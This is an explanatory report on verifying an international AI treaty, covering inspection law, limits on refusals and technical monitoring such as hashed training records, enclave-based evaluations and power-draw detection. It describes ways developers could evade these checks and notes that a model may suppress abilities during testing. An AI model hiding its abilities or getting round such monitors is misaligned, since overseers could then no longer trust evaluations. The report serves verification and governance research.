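The duty to hand over training code is the clearest example. Under the November 2025 version, reported runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so the code should contain few surprises, and nobody may legally use it to build a frontier model. If the ban were removed and the reporting range extended to today's largest models, the same duty would give a rival the developer's newest methods, making the trade-off between transparency and security much worse.

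The register of chips, the advance notice of large training runs, the protection of whistleblowers and the deadline for answering questions depend much less on the halt. Under the deadline, a government that receives a question about a possible violation must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days. Both governments could adopt all four rules while their companies went on competing.

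MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a similar path. The United States and China would first promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI and agree to share limited information. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between senior officials, periodically disclose the capabilities and hardware of their most important systems, and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after that. MIRI presents these steps as a way to reach the halt, but governments could stop after the second stage.

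A regime of this kind would miss much of the research. About half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, according to a 2025 study that Scher cited. Such experiments would fall below MIRI's limits, which is one reason the draft restricts research as well as training. Without those restrictions, governments would not hear about a new method until somebody used it in a large run, and then only if the notice mentioned it.

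### The draft under American and Chinese law

Congress would have to pass a statute before American officials could collect training code from companies and show it to foreign inspectors. Such a law would have precedent, since Congress has already made exceptions to export controls for chemical and nuclear inspectors.

The inspections raise a constitutional problem that Congress cannot remove. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution, whose Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. If a company refused entry, the government would probably need a warrant, and it would have 24 hours to get one. The chemical convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, but MIRI's article on inspections does not, so a delay in issuing the warrant could put the United States in breach. The draft also lets officials from another party inspect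 "any people or vehicles leaving the site". If a Chinese official searched an engineer outside a data centre in Texas, the search would almost certainly lead to a case in an American court.

Scher later suggested that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. This might reassure China that American judges were not protecting American companies, but an American court would probably still have to issue its own warrant.

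China's leaders would have few legal problems with the reporting rules but would find the whistleblower rules harder to accept. An engineer in Hangzhou who told foreign inspectors about a secret data centre could face an espionage charge, and a treaty right to speak would help little unless Chinese law recognised it and the police respected it. Beijing would probably also regard asylum in the United States as a reward for defection. Scher and colleagues noted a similar objection to paying whistleblowers, which states might view as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

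American officials would have the same objection if the whistleblower worked at the Pentagon. Congress could easily cancel a private non-disclosure agreement, but it would be far more reluctant to protect an official who gave classified documents to a body that shares everything with China.

### Five ways to limit a refusal

Treaty drafters can protect secrets in several other ways. All of them limit how often, where or for how long a state can withhold something, and each has a disadvantage for the state that uses it.

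When they sign a treaty, states could agree on a **closed list of excluded sites** and accept inspections everywhere else. In February 1998, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, and Iraq agreed on a list of eight presidential sites where diplomats would accompany the inspectors. The inspectors visited those sites that spring, but Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections later that year. India, by contrast, kept some sites closed under its nuclear deal with the United States, opening 14 of its 22 power reactors to IAEA inspectors but not the other eight.

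The list of excluded sites tells an adversary where the secrets are. A state could also use those sites to cheat, so an AI treaty would have to limit the number of chips at each one. At the speed that MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s would take more than three years to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Other governments could roughly check such a limit from outside by watching the site's power supply and cooling.

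A treaty could give each state a quota of refusals, such as two inspections a year that it may refuse without giving a reason. No major arms control treaty appears to include such a rule, although several limit the number of inspections. American courts similarly let each side's lawyers reject a fixed number of jurors without explanation. A state with five sensitive sites would have to think carefully before using a refusal, since it might need it more later in the year. But a cheating state with one secret site could refuse every request to see it, year after year. The treaty would have to forbid a second refusal for the same site, and even then the first refusal would give the state time to move the equipment.

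Under a duty of alternative proof, a host state that keeps inspectors from seeing something secret must show in another way that it is complying. The chemical and nuclear agreements both contain versions of this duty. Meeting it takes staff time, causes delay, and usually requires the host to reveal something close to the secret.

**Review by cleared third parties.** The OPCW and the IAEA both use international inspectors whom states can reject in advance. The host has to trust them, and a hostile government may recruit some of them, as the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq showed. The inspectors also have to be paid. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its share. MIRI's technical body would be even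 more exposed, because at first its whole budget would come from the United States and China. Either could cripple the inspections by withholding its money, without refusing any inspection.

With an **expiry date**, a state could withhold information for a fixed period and would then have to disclose it or ask for an extension. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that time-limited exemptions can shrink. After rich countries banned most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, farmers who had no substitute could keep using it, but governments had to apply regularly for new exemptions. The amount allowed for the United States fell from more than 9,000 tonnes for 2005 to under 300 for 2016. But those exemptions were from a ban on a chemical, and expiry dates for security exemptions in disclosure treaties are so far only a proposal.

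Time limits on secrecy would suit many AI secrets because these lose their value quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a rival would need only a ninth as much, so a developer would have less reason to hide how it had trained its model. The location of an intelligence agency's data centre would stay sensitive for longer, and the agency would keep asking for extensions.

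| Device | Cost to the inspected state | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of excluded sites | Reveals where the secrets are | Partial: Iraq in 1998, India's reactors |
| Quota of refusals | Each refusal leaves fewer for later and draws attention to the site | None known in arms control |
| Duty of alternative proof | Time, staff and some disclosure | Chemical and nuclear inspections |
| Review by cleared third parties | Outsiders learn secrets, with little compensation if they leak | Chemical and nuclear inspections |
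| Expiry date | Must disclose eventually or justify an extension | Environmental exemptions only |

An AI treaty could combine several of these clauses. It could exclude a few small intelligence sites by name and require access or alternative proof within a few days everywhere else. A state that wanted to hide a large training run would then have to use either an excluded site, which would have too few chips, or a site where a flat refusal would break the treaty. The alternative proof would be the weakest part, because an inspector can't tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it from a doorway, whereas a chemical inspector can learn a good deal from there.

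## Proving a claim about AI without revealing the rest

An inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. The owner will not open it, because the shape and mass of a warhead's parts are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. A radiation detector could tell the inspector what is inside, but its readings would also help the inspector work out the warhead's design. Since the 1990s, physicists have tried to solve this problem with an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

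Researchers now propose similar methods for AI. A government could use them to prove that a data centre had not trained a forbidden model, or that a model had passed a safety test, without showing anyone the code, the weights or the test questions. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, other states would be better able to detect violations while gaining little military advantage from what they learned.

### Green light, red light

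In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency started the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for the agency to monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Some of it was still in weapon parts, which neither country would show to foreign inspectors. They designed a system in which detectors would measure the radiation coming from a container, and a computer would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The inspectors would see only a light for each answer.

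In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos successfully demonstrated such a system on a real weapon part while Russian officials watched. But the initiative ended in 2002 with prototypes and a draft agreement, and neither country ever submitted classified plutonium for inspection.

Later projects ran into the problem of trusting the device. The owner of the warhead fears that the device will secretly store its readings, and the inspector fears that it will show green whatever is in the container, so each side would like to build it. After the device has measured a real warhead, the owner will not let the inspector take it apart, because some of the data may still be inside. Britain and Norway, which began building a barrier together in 2007, faced the same problem. One remedy is to make several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to dismantle.

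Physicists at Princeton tried to do without the electronics. In their method, the owner secretly preloads a set of detectors with the opposite of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 600 to another, the owner preloads them with 700 and 400. After the measurement both show 1,000, so the inspector learns that the warhead is genuine but learns nothing about its design. A fake would leave uneven totals. The team reported a successful test in 2016, using blocks of metal instead of a warhead.

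AI chips are far more complicated than any of these devices. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya judged that thirty years of nuclear research had produced no electronics that both sides could trust except extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any components, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change would probably not be visible even under an electron microscope.

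### What goes in and what comes out

The methods for AI differ in how much secret information they need and in how much they can prove.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What stays hidden | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments and spot checks | Records of a training run | Hashes at first, then a match or mismatch for each record checked | Weights, data and code | Works for samples of a model's answers, needs research for training |
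| Re-running work in a shared data centre | Selected records and the other side's checking software | A verdict | The records and the software | Design only |
| Secured evaluation | A model and a set of test questions | A score | The weights from the tester, the questions from the developer | Tried on a small commercial model |
| Power monitoring | Electricity readings | An alarm if the pattern looks like training | Everything about the model | Tested on one chip and in simulations |
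| Network monitoring | All traffic in and out of a data centre | Hashes | The traffic itself | Design only |

### Committing to a record and checking it later

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix a record now and choose later whether to reveal it. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. With the common standard SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows how to recover a file from its hash except by guessing, or how to make a second file with the same hash.

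The hypothetical frontier model described earlier was trained on 35,000 chips for 100 days. Suppose its developer divides the run into 10,000 segments of about 14 minutes each. After each segment, the developer saves the weights and a list of the data used, and sends a hash of these files to the other government. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the model, but the developer can no longer alter a saved file without someone noticing.

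When the run is over, the other government picks 300 segments at random. For each one, the developer gives the files to a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks that the files match the hashes, repeats the training from the segment's starting weights, and checks that it arrives at the same final weights. The other government sees only whether each segment matched.

Suppose the developer falsified a share p of the segments, perhaps because the chips were secretly training a different model at the time. The chance that k random checks will catch at least one false segment is

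1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Checking 300 of the 10,000 segments repeats 3 per cent of the computation, which would occupy about 1,050 chips for another 100 days. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, the checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 10 segments are false, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Spot checks therefore catch violations that need a lot of computing more reliably than small ones.

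Checking a model's answers to users takes much less computation than checking its training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) calculates that re-running 3,200 random samples would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a developer that misreported one answer in a thousand, however many answers the model gave. This would take roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, handles in a day.

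The re-run has to match the original exactly, and AI chips make this difficult. They round numbers as they add them up, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If the checking government tolerates small differences, a dishonest developer can use them to hide things. Cankaya found that answers from a wide range of models matched to the last digit, as long as the developer had recorded details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chip was handling at once. The tests covered only models answering questions on Nvidia chips. Training uses some operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can replace them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accordingly rated proofs of training as still needing research.

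A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without anyone having to repeat it or see the data, but the technique is still too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for a full proof at hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of weights. The paper's own method commits cryptographically to a record of the computation and reveals a few random entries, which takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

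### A computer that both sides trust

Someone still has to provide the trusted computer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build, guard and inspect together. The developer's government would send in the records, and the other government its checking software. Each side could keep parts of its material secret from the other, and only the verdict would leave the building.

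The checking government has secrets to protect too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) pointed out that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that knew the questions in advance could also train its model to pass them without making it any safer. The paper also noted that both governments can read every line of a checking program before it runs and confirm that it keeps only what it needs, which they cannot do with a human inspector's memory.

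The proposal leaves open where the building would stand. Oxford's researchers noted that the location could affect what happens if a party leaves the agreement, since the host country could seize whatever was inside. Cankaya's working draft avoids this by putting the checking equipment inside the developer's own data centre, so that no confidential data leaves the site even in encrypted form. The process would work like this:

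1. Devices on the network cables compute hashes of all traffic in and out of a group of AI chips, and send the hashes to both governments.
2. The other government later picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them.
3. The developer feeds that data into a sealed room with at least three separate computers. Each government trusts one of them, and a third party supplies another.
4. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the work and decides whether it broke the rules.
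5. If the computers agree, the verdict leaves on a fibre-optic cable that both governments can watch.

Neither government has to trust the other's chips. A splitter made of fused glass fibres copies every outgoing message to the developer's side, so that side can confirm the message contains only what it should. Inspectors can check the glass with a microscope. Re-running a large model takes powerful chips that neither side can fully inspect. Each government's simple, trusted computer would therefore give the work to such a chip without revealing the answer the developer had claimed, so a sabotaged chip could not fake a match.

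Small amounts of information could still leak. One government's computer could be rigged to give a wrong result and stop the verdict from leaving, and the missing verdict would itself be a signal. The draft therefore suggests limiting how many such faults the parties tolerate before they investigate.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) works out the network part in more detail. A data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store its outgoing traffic for as long as the other side could ask about it. In the worst case, storing a year's traffic would require about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. A bigger problem is that a developer could hide data in its model's answers by making choices that look like rounding errors. A fully used data centre with 200,000 chips could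 leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-running would largely prevent this.

Nobody has built the whole system. In a working draft, Cankaya aims for equipment that costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1 per cent, and that engineers could install within weeks or months. Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes in the draft.

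### Testing a model without seeing it

Secured evaluation is further along because it uses a feature that chip makers already sell. Some recent chips can create an enclave, a sealed area where data is encrypted so that neither the rest of the machine nor its owner can read it. The chip also issues a signed statement identifying the program running inside. A developer and a tester can therefore agree on a program and check that the enclave is running it before the developer sends in the model's secret weights and the tester sends in the secret questions.

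In August 2026 Google announced a pilot of this method. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside testers examined one of the company's models without seeing its weights, while Google could not see the questions. The testers were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software.

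The Google pilot is better evidence than an earlier trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, because it involved real secrets. In April 2026 Harack cited the earlier trial as a sign that the method could already work at scale, but OpenMined later explained that it had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and public test questions. The Google pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and its enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so a Chinese tester would have to trust both Google and the American company that made the chips.

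A thorough evaluation also needs to look inside the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that questioning a model cannot reliably reveal abilities it is suppressing, and proposes an enclave that lets testers study its internal signals without extracting its weights. Such studies run more slowly in an enclave. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells secured computing, reported that the Brussels organisation Pour Demain had measured a slowdown of 33 to 38 per cent on a model with 744 billion weights. This slowdown is tolerable for an occasional test but would be expensive for a service with millions of users.

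An enclave cannot keep data encrypted while the chip processes it. As Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains, the calculation needs direct access to the weights, the questions and the answers. Anyone who broke into the chip could therefore read all of them. Harack considered enclaves probably good enough for commercial models, but thought it might be foolhardy to rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

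### Watching the electricity

A meter on a building's supply cable could detect AI training without access to the developer's files or computers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's electricity use rises and falls in a rhythm. Electricity use is much less regular when a model is answering users' questions.

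Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training from simulated power readings. With five minutes of readings, their method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs that the developer did not try to hide. They also tested eight ways of hiding training. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. In its strongest form, this concealed training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute readings, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, training this way also took roughly two to nearly four times as much computation to reach the same result.

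A second study used real hardware, but only one chip and a tiny model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the chip's current during permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 35,000 chips would raise about 4,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine the readings or tolerate slower detection.

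The recordings of permitted work are the weak point of this method. The inspectors make them on the developer's own chips, so the developer can secretly run some training at the same time. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the program missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

### How soon, and what the methods miss

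Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could within a few years with a serious effort. They thought engineers might need as little as several months to build monitoring devices that sit outside the AI chips, but new security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design and sell a new generation. Harack repeated the estimate of a few years in April 2026. Secured evaluation of ordinary commercial models could come sooner. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that a regulator could require enclaves for running models within two or three years, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented offering them.

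The Oxford estimate is more cautious than it sounds, because the researchers assumed that developers would learn to spread training over many small sites and that armies would use AI for secret work. They were much less hopeful about rules on AI-enabled weapons, which they expected states to have only a limited ability to verify even after five years of serious effort. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military actions is largely about such weapons, so these methods would do little to confirm compliance with it.

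None of the methods works on an undeclared data centre. A developer could keep perfect records at one site and train a forbidden model at another. MIRI recommended in 2026 that governments track chips from the factories, because few companies make them. Satellites, spies and whistleblowers would have to help find the sites that chip tracking missed.

The small experiments that produce many new training methods are also hard to detect, because they would barely change a building's power use and could run on computers the agreement doesn't cover. MIRI listed the growing efficiency of training methods among the main unsolved problems.

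The value of a secure test depends on its questions. MIRI noted that AI abilities were improving faster than testers' methods of measuring them. An enclave can prove that a model scored 40 per cent on a particular test, but not that the score reflects the model's full ability, or that a model with that score is safe. The developer might also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Hashes can show whether the tested weights are identical to those in service, but only at sites where somebody is checking.

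A mismatch does not prove cheating, because a faulty chip or a programming error can make an honest re-run fail. Cankaya's working draft cites American intelligence on Iraq before 2003 as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence, and recommends that the parties agree beforehand on how to investigate. Each step of an investigation would probably require the developer to reveal more, so a state with secrets to protect would want to know in advance how far it could go.

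### Is a yes-or-no answer still a secret?

These methods would make many disclosures easier under the secrecy laws. A passing result from a test of a commercial model would rarely meet the American conditions for classification and would give a competitor little of commercial value. The company would still have to consent, but only to the release of one fact instead of a report.

Even a one-word answer can be secret. Suppose a shared data centre ran an American program for marking answers about nuclear weapons, and Chinese testers could submit their own bomb designs and see only "right" or "wrong". Every answer would be nuclear weapons data, which Congress has not allowed officials to give to China. A statement that no training took place at a classified site in March could also be sensitive, because it would help a rival guess what the site was for.

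A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a secret number, since ten are enough to pick out one value from 1,024. If a government could repeatedly ask whether a training run had exceeded a limit, and choose a new limit each time, it would soon know the size of the run almost exactly. American rules allow officials to classify a collection of individually harmless facts, so lawyers would have to examine the whole list of permitted questions. They would also have to clear both possible answers in advance. If they cleared only the answer that showed compliance, the other government would take silence to mean that the run had exceeded the limit.

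A cautious official might refuse to treat every hash as harmless, because a hash can confirm a guess about a secret file. A hash cannot be turned back into a file, but someone who suspects what the file contains can hash the guess and compare. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculated that a determined attacker could recover a meaningful text of up to about seven tokens this way within a month. Hashing longer records together, or adding random characters to each one, prevents this. Even then, a government that held the hash of a company's training code could confirm that a copy stolen by a spy was authentic.

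The location of the trusted computer also matters legally. American export rules do not generally count the transfer of encrypted technology as an export, but this exemption does not cover data deliberately stored in China. A neutral data centre abroad would also have to decrypt the records to re-run them, so an American company would probably need a licence to send it controlled training methods. Equipment inside the company's own building would avoid that problem, although the rules were not written with a foreign government's sealed computer in mind.

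China's Counter-Espionage Law is vaguer, so an engineer in Hangzhou could not be sure that sending hashes abroad was legal. The Chinese government could remove this doubt by declaring in advance that particular hashes and verdicts are not secrets.

Congress would still have to pass a law to make companies take part, whichever method was used. But these methods would make it harder to use secrecy as an excuse. A treaty could name one that a host must offer as alternative proof when it bars inspectors from a room. If the host refused that too, it would have to explain which secret a passing result would have revealed.
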